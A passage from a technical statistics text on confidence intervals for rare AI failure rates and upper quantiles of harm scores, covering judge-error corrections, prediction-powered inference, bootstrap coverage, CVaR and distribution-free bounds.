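Suppose the calibration sample has only 200 harmless outputs. There is a 37% chance that the judge flags none of them. Then f̂ = 0, the correction removes no false positives, and the plug-in variance and the bootstrap both treat the false-positive rate as known to be zero. If the judge also flags 45 of 50 true failures, the plug-in interval for the corrected rate is 0.57% to 0.74%, and the bootstrap interval is nearly the same. Lee and colleagues' version adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each part of the calibration sample, which widens the interval to 0 to 1.2%. An interval that wide is nearly useless for a safety decision, but it fairly reflects the uncertainty that remains with only 200 labels.

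The best coverage figures for this situation come from antibody surveys early in the COVID-19 pandemic. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, simulated a survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,300 people tested positive, as did 2 of 401 control samples known to be uninfected. The estimated prevalence was 1.2%. They compared nominal 95% intervals over 100,000 simulated data sets:

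| Method | Coverage | Interval for the actual survey |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 90.4% | 0.3% to 2.2% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 89.5% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Projection from three exact intervals | 100% | 0.1% to 2.8% |

Their preferred fix is *test inversion*, which, like the Wilson interval, includes every prevalence that a test does not reject. The test at each prevalence uses the sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit the data at that prevalence. In 10,000 simulated data sets, four versions of this method had coverage between 92.7% and 96.3%, with intervals about as long as the delta method's. For the actual survey, all four intervals had a lower limit of zero.

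Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, guarantee coverage by trying every plausible combination of error rates instead of only the best-fitting one. In their simulations with 371 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, coverage was 89% for the delta method, 90% for the bootstrap and 98% for the exact method. With 3,324 controls, all three methods did reasonably well. Weighting the results by population group lowered the bootstrap's coverage, to as little as 80% when the test had no false positives.

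A random calibration sample may also contain no true failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this happens in 37% of samples of 1,000, and ŝ is then undefined. The evaluator can add failures from elsewhere, because the Rogan-Gladen formula uses separate error rates for failures and harmless outputs. But the judge must catch the added failures about as often as those in the test. If humans look for failures only among outputs the judge flagged, the estimated sensitivity will be 100% because every failure they find is one the judge caught.

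### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, does not estimate s and f at all. Humans label a random sample of H outputs, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's rate exceeds the human rate on that sample. Subtracting this excess from the judge's rate on the large sample gives

μ̂ = r̂ − (1/H) Σ_j (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

where Ŷ_j is the judge's label and Y_j the human one. The variance is r(1 − r)/N plus the variance of Ŷ_j − Y_j divided by H. In the applications in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals that treated machine predictions as true labels missed the true value every time.

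A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

μ̂ = (human rate on the small sample) + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small one)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The data determine the λ that minimises the variance. In the example, with 2,000 random human labels and 100,000 judged outputs, the standard errors are:

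| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.071 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.18 |
| PPI | 0.16 |
| PPI++ with the best λ, about 0.15 | 0.066 |

Ordinary PPI gives an estimate more than twice as noisy as one that ignores the judge. Even with PPI++, the 2,000 labels give only as much precision as about 2,300 would without the judge. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. This judge's squared correlation is 0.14, even though it is 99.5% accurate.

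*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an imperfect judge, PPI always has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that no method does better than PPI++ with the best λ for yes-or-no labels. But PPI requires the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample of those under test. If the evaluator had chosen the labelled outputs so that half were true failures, PPI would estimate the 0.1% rate as 5.3%. Rogan-Gladen would still be valid, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on those under test.

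The stratified form (*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, 2024) applies the correction within each group and takes a weighted sum of the corrected rates. It can also use a different λ in each group, which helps if the judge is more reliable in some groups than in others.

For the bootstrap form, Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, gives these steps:

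1. Redraw the human-labelled outputs, keeping each one's two labels together, and separately redraw the outputs that only the judge labelled.
2. Compute the judge's estimate on the redrawn large sample, then add the human estimate minus the judge's estimate on the redrawn small sample.
3. Repeat and take percentiles, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

This works for quantities such as correlations, for which the formulas are hard to derive. Zrnic tested it on 100 random splits of each data set. For the share of galaxies with spiral arms, the intervals were about as wide as those from the PPI formula and had about the intended coverage. For median gene expression, they were considerably narrower than the formula's intervals.

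Neither form solves the problem of rare failures. With probability 14%, the 2,000 human-labelled outputs contain no true failure. The human labels are then all zero, so their estimated covariance with the judge's labels is zero, which makes λ zero too. The PPI++ interval and its bootstrap counterpart then contain only the value 0. The exact bound from the human labels alone, 3/2,000 or 0.15%, is still valid.

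### Having humans check the flagged outputs

Cai and colleagues suggest retesting everyone who tests positive. For the judge in the example, humans would check all 590 flagged outputs and a random 3,000 of the rest. They would confirm about 90 failures among the flagged outputs and most likely find none among the 3,000. Combining exact limits for the two parts gives a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.26%. If humans had instead labelled 3,590 randomly chosen outputs and found four failures, the interval would be 0.03% to 0.29%.

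The judge raises the lower confidence limit considerably, because it flags real failures that humans can then confirm. It barely reduces the upper limit, which depends on how many failures the judge missed, and only human labels on unflagged outputs can bound that number. More complex methods for choosing which outputs to label have the same problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports severe undercoverage for rare events when the labelling budget is limited.

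### Coverage with model judges

Experiments on model judges have mostly involved common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, using 1,000 test items, 200 calibration items and true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Over 10,000 repetitions at each rate, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates, while corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. They then estimated six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, calibrating on a random 10% of the human votes. Over 100 random splits, coverage was 95% to 99%, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

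Chen and colleagues tested two model judges on about 400 to 500 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, with human labels on 10% of the votes. Over 1,000 splits, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals from raw judge labels ranged from zero to nearly 100%. PPI++ intervals had close to 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals had 100% coverage but were 76 to 96 points wide.

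Coverage is less dependable with very few labels. In simulations with 20 human labels, *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found coverage of 81% to 87% for a variant that first recalibrates the judge's scores with a flexible curve. Fitting each item's correction without using that item raised coverage to 91% to 93%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked models using PPI with human labels on 5% of the items and found coverage of 89% to 95% on three benchmarks. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because most versions were too narrow.

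The lowest true rate was 10% in Chen and colleagues' simulations, and the lowest nonzero true rate was 5% in Lee and colleagues'. The antibody surveys, with rates of about 1%, are closer to the case of harmful outputs, and the standard intervals for those surveys contained the true rate less often than they should.

### Judge errors that differ between groups

A single correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and calibrated this judge on 164 pairs. Its bootstrap redraws whole papers and the judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), so the interval includes calibration noise, but it applies the same sensitivity and specificity to all 65,704 pairs.

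Suppose two groups have equal traffic and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its false-positive rate is 0.2% in group A and 0.8% in group B. A pooled calibration sample gives the average, 0.5%. The table shows two possible situations:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal true rates** | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Flagged | 0.29% | 0.89% |
| After the shared correction | −0.23% | 0.43% |
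| **Different true rates** | 0.77% | 0.10% |
| Flagged | 0.89% | 0.89% |
| After the shared correction | 0.43% | 0.43% |

In the first situation, the corrected rates differ by 0.67 points even though the true rates are equal. With 50,000 outputs per group and a well-estimated sensitivity, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.56 to 0.78 points. A small calibration sample would not widen it much, because noise in the shared f̂ shifts both groups' estimates equally and largely cancels. In the second situation, the correction removes a nearly eightfold difference. The overall rate is about right in both situations, so checking it would not reveal the problem. But if the evaluator replaced group A's −0.23% with zero before averaging, the overall estimate in the first situation would be 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. A search for the worst group is particularly prone to error because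 it favours groups where the judge raises the most false alarms.

The groups can also be two models being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge and one Rogan-Gladen correction shared by both models, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that narrowly excluded the true value.

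Fiedler explains that a shared correction multiplies any mismatch in the judge's error rates by 1/(s − f). For Gemma's biology answers, s − f was only 0.09, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between models, both with intervals. But on mathematics questions, the shared correction produced a false gap of 9 points between two almost equally accurate models, even though the interval for the difference in s − f included zero.

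Calibrating the judge separately in each group removes the bias, but it takes many human labels when failures are rare. With 1,000 human-labelled harmless outputs per group, the judge would typically produce two false positives in group A and eight in group B. The exact confidence intervals for the false-positive rates, 0.02% to 0.72% for A and 0.35% to 1.57% for B, overlap. Even this many labels might therefore be too few to detect a difference large enough to hide an eightfold gap in true failure rates.

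## Quantiles when each prompt's harm score is observed directly

Some judges give a score instead of a yes-or-no label, to show how bad an output is. For example, the toxicity classifier Detoxify rates a text from 0 to 1. An evaluator can then estimate the score that the worst 1% of cases reach or exceed, which is the upper quantile q_α with α = 1%, or the 99th percentile.

Quantiles are easiest to estimate when prompts are drawn independently and each has one accurately known score. A prompt has a single score when the model always gives it the same output. If outputs vary and the evaluator scores one per prompt, the same methods work, but the quantile describes single outputs rather than prompts. Quantiles of failure probabilities are harder to estimate when each probability is itself estimated from a few outputs, because the estimation noise distorts the quantiles.

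Here q is the quantile and τ is 1 − α, so τ = 0.99 for the 99th percentile. The examples use 1,000 prompts from a hypothetical population in which the fraction of scores above x is e^(−x/0.05). The population's average score is 0.05 and its 99th percentile is 0.230.

### Order-statistic intervals

Sort the scores from the lowest, X_(1), to the highest, X_(n). These sorted values are the *order statistics*. If the distribution is continuous, each score has probability τ of being at or below q. The number of scores at or below q, K, is therefore binomial whatever the shape of the distribution. X_(r) is at or below q exactly when at least r scores are, and X_(s) is above q exactly when fewer than s scores are at or below it. Hence

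P(X_(r) ≤ q < X_(s)) = P(r ≤ K ≤ s − 1) = Σ_{j=r}^{s−1} C(n, j) τ^j (1 − τ)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The evaluator picks r and s so that the sum is at least 95%. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives an example with 100 observations, where the 85th and 97th lowest values form a 95.2% interval for the 90th percentile. For the 99th percentile and 1,000 prompts, allowing at most a 2.5% error on each side, the interval runs from the 18th-highest score to the 4th-highest. In the hypothetical population that is about 0.20 to 0.28 on average.

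The highest score is the largest upper limit this method can give. It falls below q only if all n scores do, which has probability τ^n. For the highest score to be a 95% upper bound on the 99th percentile, 0.99^n must be at most 0.05, so the evaluator needs at least 299 prompts. The requirement is roughly 3/α prompts, which is the rule of three again. Bounding the score that 1 prompt in 1,000 exceeds takes 2,995 prompts, and bounding the score that 1 in 10,000 exceeds takes about 30,000. With fewer prompts, any upper limit below the maximum possible score depends on an assumption about the shape of the tail.

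### The plug-in interval and its density

The share of sampled scores at or below q has a standard error of √(τ(1 − τ)/n), or 0.31 percentage points in the example. Dividing by the slope of the distribution function at q converts this error in the share into an error in the score. The slope is the density f(q), which measures how closely scores are packed around q:

SE of q̂ ≈ √(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

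In the example, f(q) is 0.2, so the standard error is 0.016 and the 95% interval is q̂ ± 0.031. The order-statistic interval reaches further up because scores become sparser towards the top, so q̂ can underestimate the quantile by more than it can overestimate it.

The evaluator doesn't know the density f(q), which Cheung and Lee describe as difficult to estimate. One could estimate it by counting the scores in a window extending 0.02 on either side of the 99th percentile, but there would be only about eight, so the count would have a random error of about 35%. An estimate 35% too high makes the confidence interval about a quarter too narrow. The true density also falls by more than half across the window. A narrower window would contain fewer scores, and a wider one would average over densities that differ even more. *Exploiting the Quantile Optimality Ratio to Obtain Better Confidence Intervals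 for Quantiles* (2015) proposes better ways to choose the window, but considers only quantiles between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

### Woodruff's interval

In 1952 the survey statistician Woodruff published a method that never estimates the density. Shah and Vaish, in *Confidence Intervals for Quantile Estimation from Complex Survey Data*, break it into three steps, which here become:

1. Estimate the share of scores at or below q̂, and the standard error of that share.
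2. Form the interval τ ± 1.96 standard errors for the share.
3. Take the sample quantiles at the two ends of that interval.

With 1,000 prompts, step 2 gives 98.4% to 99.6%, and step 3 gives the 17th-highest and 4th-highest scores. This is almost the order-statistic interval.

This works surprisingly well in the tail, given that step 2 is a Wald interval and Wald intervals are poor for rare events. Sitter and Wu (2001), in *A note on Woodruff confidence intervals for quantiles*, confirmed that the intervals for the share do badly in moderate to extreme tails, while the quantile intervals built from them do very well. One reason, when prompts are independent, is that Woodruff's interval is centred on the sample quantile, where the share is τ by construction. An unlucky sample therefore cannot make the standard error too small, as it can in an ordinary Wald interval.

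With too few prompts, τ plus 1.96 standard errors exceeds 100%, so there is no sample quantile to use as the upper confidence limit. For the 99th percentile, this happens with fewer than 381 prompts.

Woodruff's method also works when prompts share templates, and only the standard error in step 1 has to change. The evaluator assigns each prompt a 1 if its harm score is above q̂ and a 0 otherwise, then computes a standard error clustered by template from these values. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) traces this approach to Woodruff and to Kish's 1965 textbook on surveys, and stresses that the design effect depends on the threshold, because prompts from one template might have similar scores overall but rarely be extreme together, or the reverse. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with ten prompts each, and the correlation between the 0-or-1 values within a template is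 0.2. The design effect is then 2.8, and the upper end in step 2 becomes 100.03%. Because this exceeds 100%, the sample gives no upper limit for the 99th percentile, although it would if the prompts were independent.

### How the bootstrap behaves

The bootstrap redraws prompts with their scores and recomputes the quantile. Each recomputed quantile is one of the observed scores, and which one it is depends only on how often the highest scores are redrawn. *Resampling-free bootstrap inference for quantiles* (2022) uses this to replace the redrawing with a direct calculation on ranks. The same calculation, together with the binomial formula above, gives the bootstrap's coverage for the 99th percentile with 1,000 prompts:

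| Method | Lower and upper limits | Average limits in the example | Coverage | Upper limit too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order statistics | 18th- and 4th-highest | 0.20 and 0.28 | 97.6% | 1.0% |
| Woodruff | 17th- and 4th-highest | 0.21 and 0.28 | 96.4% | 1.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 19th- and 6th-highest | 0.20 and 0.26 | 92.7% | 6.6% |

The coverage figures hold for any continuous distribution. Nearly all of the bootstrap's small shortfall in coverage comes from intervals that understate the risk. The shortfall grows quickly as the number of prompts falls. With 100 prompts, the highest score is below the true 99th percentile 37% of the time, and no bootstrap resample can contain a higher score.

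The bootstrap is valid for quantiles nearer the middle of a smooth distribution, but it improves slowly with more data. *On the error incurred using the bootstrap variance estimate when constructing confidence intervals for quantiles* (Hall and Martin, 1991) shows that the coverage error of intervals using the bootstrap standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas for most two-sided intervals it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many prompts instead of ten. The relative error of the bootstrap variance shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that error takes 16 times as many prompts. *The Convergence Rate and Asymptotic Distribution of the Bootstrap Quantile Variance Estimator* (2016) proves that the same rate applies to quantiles estimated by importance sampling.

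One proposed repair adds a little random noise to each redrawn score, which smooths out the jumps between observed values. *Iterated smoothed bootstrap confidence intervals for population quantiles* shows that repeating a version of this bootstrap on each of its own resamples makes the coverage error shrink faster than 1/n. Another repair redraws fewer than n prompts each time. *Small Resamples, Sharp Guarantees* proves that this works under a mild condition on the size of extreme values, which scores between 0 and 1 always meet. Both results are for large samples and don't help when the quantile lies at or beyond the highest observed score.

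Scores that take few values cause a separate problem. Suppose a judge rates outputs from 1 to 5 and exactly 1% of the population scores 5. The true 99th percentile is then 4, but the estimate is 4 in 58% of samples of 1,000 and 5 in the rest, and larger samples only bring the split closer to even. Methods that need a density cannot be used, and the share of bootstrap redraws that give 4 ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the sample. The order-statistic interval remains valid if it includes its end points. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) gives the argument for distributions that need not be continuous, and ties can only raise the coverage. *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) instead inverts a confidence band for the whole distribution and keeps only the values a score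 can take.

One advantage of the bootstrap over order statistics is that it can compare the 99th percentiles of two models, though the usual caution about the tail applies. The binomial argument behind order-statistic intervals covers only a single quantile, not the difference between two.

### A coverage comparison on small samples

Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, compared quantile intervals on real data from training runs rather than prompts. They trained image classifiers and regression models 500 to 1,000 times in each of 42 experiments, changing only one source of randomness, such as the initial weights. They treated each full set of results as the true distribution, drew 2,000 samples of 10, 15, 25 or 50 runs from it, and computed nominal 90% and 95% intervals for quantiles from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

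They tested the order-statistic interval, the interval with ends at τ ± 1.96 standard errors (which is Woodruff's interval for independent data), and a semiparametric bootstrap. They left out the standard bootstrap, which they considered too unstable for quantiles. The semiparametric version can draw values beyond the observed maximum, using the gap between the two highest observations to set how far the tail extends.

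With 50 runs, all three methods had close to nominal coverage. With 10 runs, coverage was nominal only for quantiles near the middle, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles. The bootstrap could still produce an interval when the other two methods had too few observations, but its coverage then fell to around 85%. Lehmann and Paromau recommend the second method as the default in many settings. Simulations with known distributions gave similar coverage, and intervals were longest for quantiles in the long tail of a skewed distribution.

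Harm scores are usually skewed in that way, and the quantiles that matter for safety are well above the 95th percentile. The results therefore support the semiparametric bootstrap for moderate quantiles but don't show that it works for the 99th percentile. It may also draw scores above 1, even when the judge's scale stops at 1.

### The average of the worst cases

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the scores above it are. If the worst 0.5% of outputs became far more toxic, the 99th percentile would not change. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) accounts for those scores by averaging over the worst fraction α of outputs. The name comes from finance, where the quantile is called the "value at risk". In the hypothetical population, the CVaR for the worst 1% is 0.280.

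The plug-in estimate is the average of the highest αn scores. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple standard error for it: the standard deviation of all n scores, after raising those below q̂ to q̂, divided by α√n. This formula does not include the density because a small error in q̂ hardly changes the average. The error changes which scores count as the worst, but the scores affected are all close to q̂. In the example, the standard error is 0.022 and the interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.32.

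This interval relies on a normal approximation, with only ten scores in the tail. A bound that holds for every possible distribution has to be much wider. By the rule of three, with 1,000 prompts, up to 0.3% of the population could score above everything in the sample. If all of that 0.3% scored 1, it would make up almost a third of the worst 1% and push the CVaR above 0.45.

### Distribution-free bounds

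Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, produce such bounds by computing a lower limit on the share of the population at or below each observed score, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold together. These limits imply an upper limit on every quantile, and averaging the quantile limits over the worst fraction gives an upper limit on CVaR. Because all the limits hold together, the evaluator may choose α after seeing the data.

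The width depends on how the permitted error is spread over the distribution. The *DKW inequality* (Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz) subtracts the same amount from the observed share at every score. With 1,000 prompts this amount is 3.9 percentage points, which is too large to give an informative bound on the 99th percentile. Such a bound would take about 15,000 prompts, compared with 299 for the order-statistic method. The *Berk-Jones* method gives much tighter limits in the tail because it uses the fact that the population share at or below X_(i) has a beta distribution, which is narrow at the extremes.

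Snell and colleagues tested the bounds on an object-recognition task. For a single quantile of the loss, the order-statistic bound was 0.166, the Berk-Jones bound was 0.179 and the DKW bound was 0.287, while the actual values were between 0.13 and 0.15. For CVaR, the best method, a version of Berk-Jones that ignores low scores, gave a bound of 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207. DKW gave a bound of 1, the largest possible loss.

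*Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, by Deng, Zollo and colleagues, uses two-sided versions to bound differences between groups, such as the gap between two groups' median scores, by subtracting one group's lower limit from the other's upper limit.

### Tail bounds on language models

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) use these bounds in *Prompt Risk Control* to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each user's message. They compared 20 system prompts for the model Flan-T5-XXL on 3,500 user queries. They required 95% confidence that the 92.5th percentile of toxicity was at most 0.05. On held-out queries, the system prompt with the highest helpfulness score exceeded this limit, while the most helpful one that passed the test stayed within it.

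The guarantee assumes that the test queries are independent draws from the queries the model will receive in use. It also leaves 7.5% of outputs unconstrained, so a model could satisfy the requirement and still give a dangerous answer to one query in a hundred.

Zollo and colleagues extend the method to a different mix of queries. They had 40,000 scored ordinary queries and 38,961 unscored ones that people had written to provoke harmful answers. A classifier estimated how much more common each kind of query was in the second set, and the method randomly kept scored queries with probability proportional to that estimate. The corrected bound on median toxicity was 0.0154, which held but was almost 19 times the actual value of 0.00083, even though a median is far easier to estimate than an upper quantile. The uncorrected bound of 0.00078 was too low. The corrected bound's confidence level is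 only 90%, because estimating the mix allows another 5% chance of error. The correction also assumes that a given query is equally likely to produce a toxic answer in both sets.

Chen, Shen and colleagues use the narrower plug-in interval to set a filter that rejects any output whose machine toxicity score is too high, to keep the quantile or CVaR of human toxicity ratings below a target. They tested it on 10,000 prompts with 40 Llama 2 7B outputs each, using Detoxify scores in place of human ratings and a deliberately biased copy of Detoxify for the machine scores. The realised risk was closer to the target than with DKW or Berk-Jones, so the filter rejected fewer outputs. For quantiles, they bootstrapped the standard error because the formula requires the density.

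Chen, Shen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but their main theorem holds only as the number of prompts goes to infinity. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) show that the difference matters in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*. They used 200 calibration examples from three image and text tasks, and asked for 90% confidence that the average loss in the worst fifth of 500 test examples would be at most 0.4. The plug-in method kept this average at or below 0.4 in only 84% of 1,000 trials. Berk-Jones did so in every trial, but was so strict that the realised average was about 0.07. Their own method succeeded in 93% to 96% of trials, with averages between 0.26 and 0.32.

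That method resembles a bootstrap with a coverage guarantee. The n calibration scores divide the possible range into n + 1 bins. If a batch of new scores comes from the same continuous distribution, every way of dividing the batch among the bins is equally likely. The method simulates such divisions, places each new score at the top of its bin, and computes the CVaR each time. The 90th percentile of the results is a 90% upper bound on the CVaR of the next batch of that size. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap, the method allows for scores above the highest one observed and counts them as the worst possible. Shi and colleagues had about 40 calibration scores in the worst fifth. Having that many in the worst 1% would take 4,000 prompts.

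### Groups with unequal weights

An evaluator who tests some groups more heavily than their share of traffic has to weight the prompts when computing a quantile. Each prompt in group g gets weight w_g/n_g, the group's traffic share divided by its number of test prompts. The weighted τ-quantile is the lowest score for which the prompts scoring at or below it have a total weight of at least τ. SAS, a statistics package, uses this definition with Woodruff's standard errors.

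Suppose a risky group makes up 5% of traffic but supplies 500 of the 1,000 test prompts. The fraction of scores above x is e^(−x/0.1) in the risky group and e^(−x/0.03) in ordinary traffic. The true 99th percentile across all traffic is 0.184. An evaluator who ignored the weights would get about 0.39, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.49. With weights, Woodruff's interval typically runs from about 0.16 to 0.23. Its standard error comes from applying the stratified variance given earlier to the share of each group's prompts that score above q̂.

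The weights also make the interval depend heavily on a few ordinary prompts. One ordinary prompt above the threshold counts as much as 19 risky ones, and on average only about one of the 500 ordinary prompts scores above 0.184. Yet the ordinary prompts contribute 85% of the variance. In about one test in ten, none of them scores above the estimated quantile, so they contribute nothing to the standard error. The upper limit is then typically about 0.18, just below the true value. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011) describes this failure in stratified surveys, where most strata may contribute nothing to the standard error. It cites a 1988 comparison in which the bootstrap did better than Woodruff's method in such cases and worse in others.

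The Fay-Feuer interval for weighted counts gives a more cautious upper limit. For each threshold, the evaluator counts the prompts above it in each group and computes the interval's upper limit for the weighted share of prompts above it. The lowest threshold at which that limit is no more than 1% is an upper limit for the 99th percentile. In this example, the upper limit for the percentile is typically about 0.26, because the calculation allows for one extra ordinary prompt above the threshold.

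## Quantiles of failure probabilities that are themselves estimated

Suppose every prompt in a population has a failure probability of exactly 1%, so the true 99th percentile is also 1%. An evaluator draws 1,000 of these prompts, samples 100 outputs from each, and estimates each prompt's failure probability by dividing its number of failures by 100. The estimates differ between prompts only because of estimation noise. About 8% of the prompts fail three or more times, and the 99th percentile of the estimates is 4% in nearly every such study.

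The bootstrap does not reveal the error. Redrawing prompts, each with its estimate, usually gives an interval from 3% to 4% or from 4% to 4%, and adding prompts only narrows it around 4%. Also redrawing the outputs within each redrawn prompt makes the error worse, because it counts the sampling noise twice. The interval then typically runs from 5% to 6%, which excludes even the observed 4%.

This noise is harmless in an average because the errors cancel. But an upper quantile, like a search for the worst group, picks out the prompts whose errors happened to be positive. Sampling more outputs reduces the problem only slowly. With 1,000 outputs per prompt, the estimated 99th percentile would still be 1.8%. With very few outputs, the estimates are also coarse. In Broadwater and Broadwater's evaluation, 1.5% of prompts failed at least once in five outputs, so the 99th percentile of the estimates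 was at least 20%, the smallest nonzero value possible with five outputs.

### How noise shifts a quantile

In *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, Jochmans and Weidner calculate the bias for populations whose true values differ. They have economic data in mind, such as estimates of teachers' effects on pupils from a few test scores.

Let F(x) be the share of prompts with p_i at or below x, so the tail share is 1 − F(x). Let f be the density of p_i, and let F̂(x) be the share of *estimates* at or below x. The estimate for a prompt with p_i = x has noise variance σ²(x)/m, where σ²(x) = x(1 − x) for yes-or-no outputs.

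Take constant σ² first. A prompt whose estimate is off by δ counts as "at or below x" if its true probability is at or below x − δ, and

F(x − δ) ≈ F(x) − δ f(x) + ½ δ² f′(x)

Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because the errors average zero, and turns δ² into σ²/m. If the noise variance depends on p_i, σ² moves inside the derivative:

E[F̂(x)] − F(x) ≈ b_F(x)/m, where b_F(x) = ½ × d/dx [σ²(x) f(x)]

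In an upper tail there are usually more prompts just below x than just above it, so noise carries more of them up past x than down. F̂ is then too low and the tail share too high. Dividing by the density and changing the sign gives the bias of the estimated quantile q̂:

E[q̂] − q ≈ b_q/m, where b_q = −b_F(q)/f(q)

If the true values are normal with mean η and variance ψ², and σ² is constant, this becomes

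b_q = σ²(q − η) / (2ψ²)

which is positive above the median. Upper quantiles are overstated and lower ones understated. (The sentence that follows this formula in the paper has the two the wrong way round.) If the noise variance is a tenth of the true variance, every quantile is about 5% too far from the mean.

An example closer to failure probabilities is the population used earlier for harm scores, where the fraction of prompts above x is e^(−x/0.05) and the 99th percentile is 23%. With binomial noise, b_q is about 1.5, so the percentile estimated from 100 outputs per prompt is about 1.5 percentage points too high. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls to about 84%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.5 points, and coverage falls to about 14%.

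The bias is proportional to 1/m and the standard error to 1/√n, so an uncorrected interval is valid only if n/m² tends to zero. If the noise is symmetric, subtracting the leading bias leaves an error of order 1/m², and the condition for the corrected distribution function weakens to n/m⁴ tending to zero. If the noise is skewed, the remaining error is of order 1/m^1.5, so n/m³ must tend to zero. With 1,000 prompts and 10 outputs each, n/m² is 10, n/m³ is 1 and n/m⁴ is 0.1. These conditions describe limits and don't give a safe cutoff. In the example with 84% coverage, n/m² was only 0.1.

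### Removing the leading bias

The *split-sample jackknife* exploits the fact that halving the number of outputs doubles the bias:

1. Divide each prompt's outputs into two halves.
2. Compute the quantile q̂ from all m outputs, and q̂₁ and q̂₂ from the halves.
3. Report 2q̂ − (q̂₁ + q̂₂)/2.

The *analytic correction* estimates b_F directly:

1. For each prompt, compute σ̂_i² = p̂_i(1 − p̂_i).
2. Choose a bandwidth h, which sets how far from q̂ a prompt can lie and still count, and compute b̂_F = [1/(2nh²)] Σ_i σ̂_i² u_i φ(u_i), where u_i = (p̂_i − q̂)/h and φ is the standard normal density.
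3. Report the sample quantile at level τ + b̂_F/m instead of τ.

In the example with a true 99th percentile of 23%, step 3 gives roughly the 98.7th percentile of the estimates. This avoids dividing by an estimated density, which is unreliable in a tail. Jochmans and Weidner choose h by cross-validation.

For a confidence interval, they recommend bootstrapping the corrected estimate. The evaluator redraws prompts, repeats the correction on each redrawn sample and takes percentiles of the results. Each prompt keeps its original estimates, including those from its two halves if the jackknife is used, so the bootstrap doesn't add a second round of noise to them. In large samples, the corrected quantile has the same variance as the uncorrected one.

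Jochmans and Weidner tested the analytic correction on 10,000 simulated data sets with normal true values and normal noise. The noise in a single measurement had five times the variance of the true values. The table converts their error rates into the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the share of units below the true 80th and 90th percentiles:

| Units × measurements | 80th, uncorrected | 80th, corrected | 90th, uncorrected | 90th, corrected |
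|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 3 | 44% | 91% | 52% | 94% |
| 100 × 4 | 26% | 92% | 30% | 95% |
| 200 × 5 | 10% | 92% | 9% | 94% |

The uncorrected intervals got worse as the data grew, because n rose faster than m². The jackknife gave almost identical results for the distribution function and slightly better ones for quantiles. Jochmans and Weidner recommend it whenever the original measurements are available. They also applied it to 2,448 price differences between US cities, each followed for 72 quarters. Even with 72 measurements per price difference, the tails of the uncorrected distribution of average differences fell outside the 95% band around the corrected one.

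Shrinking each estimate towards the overall mean is a standard way to improve individual estimates, but it doesn't solve the problem because it makes the estimates too similar. When the true values and the noise are both normal with equal variance, quantiles of the raw estimates are 41% too far from the mean, and quantiles of the shrunken estimates are 29% too close.

### Failure probabilities near zero

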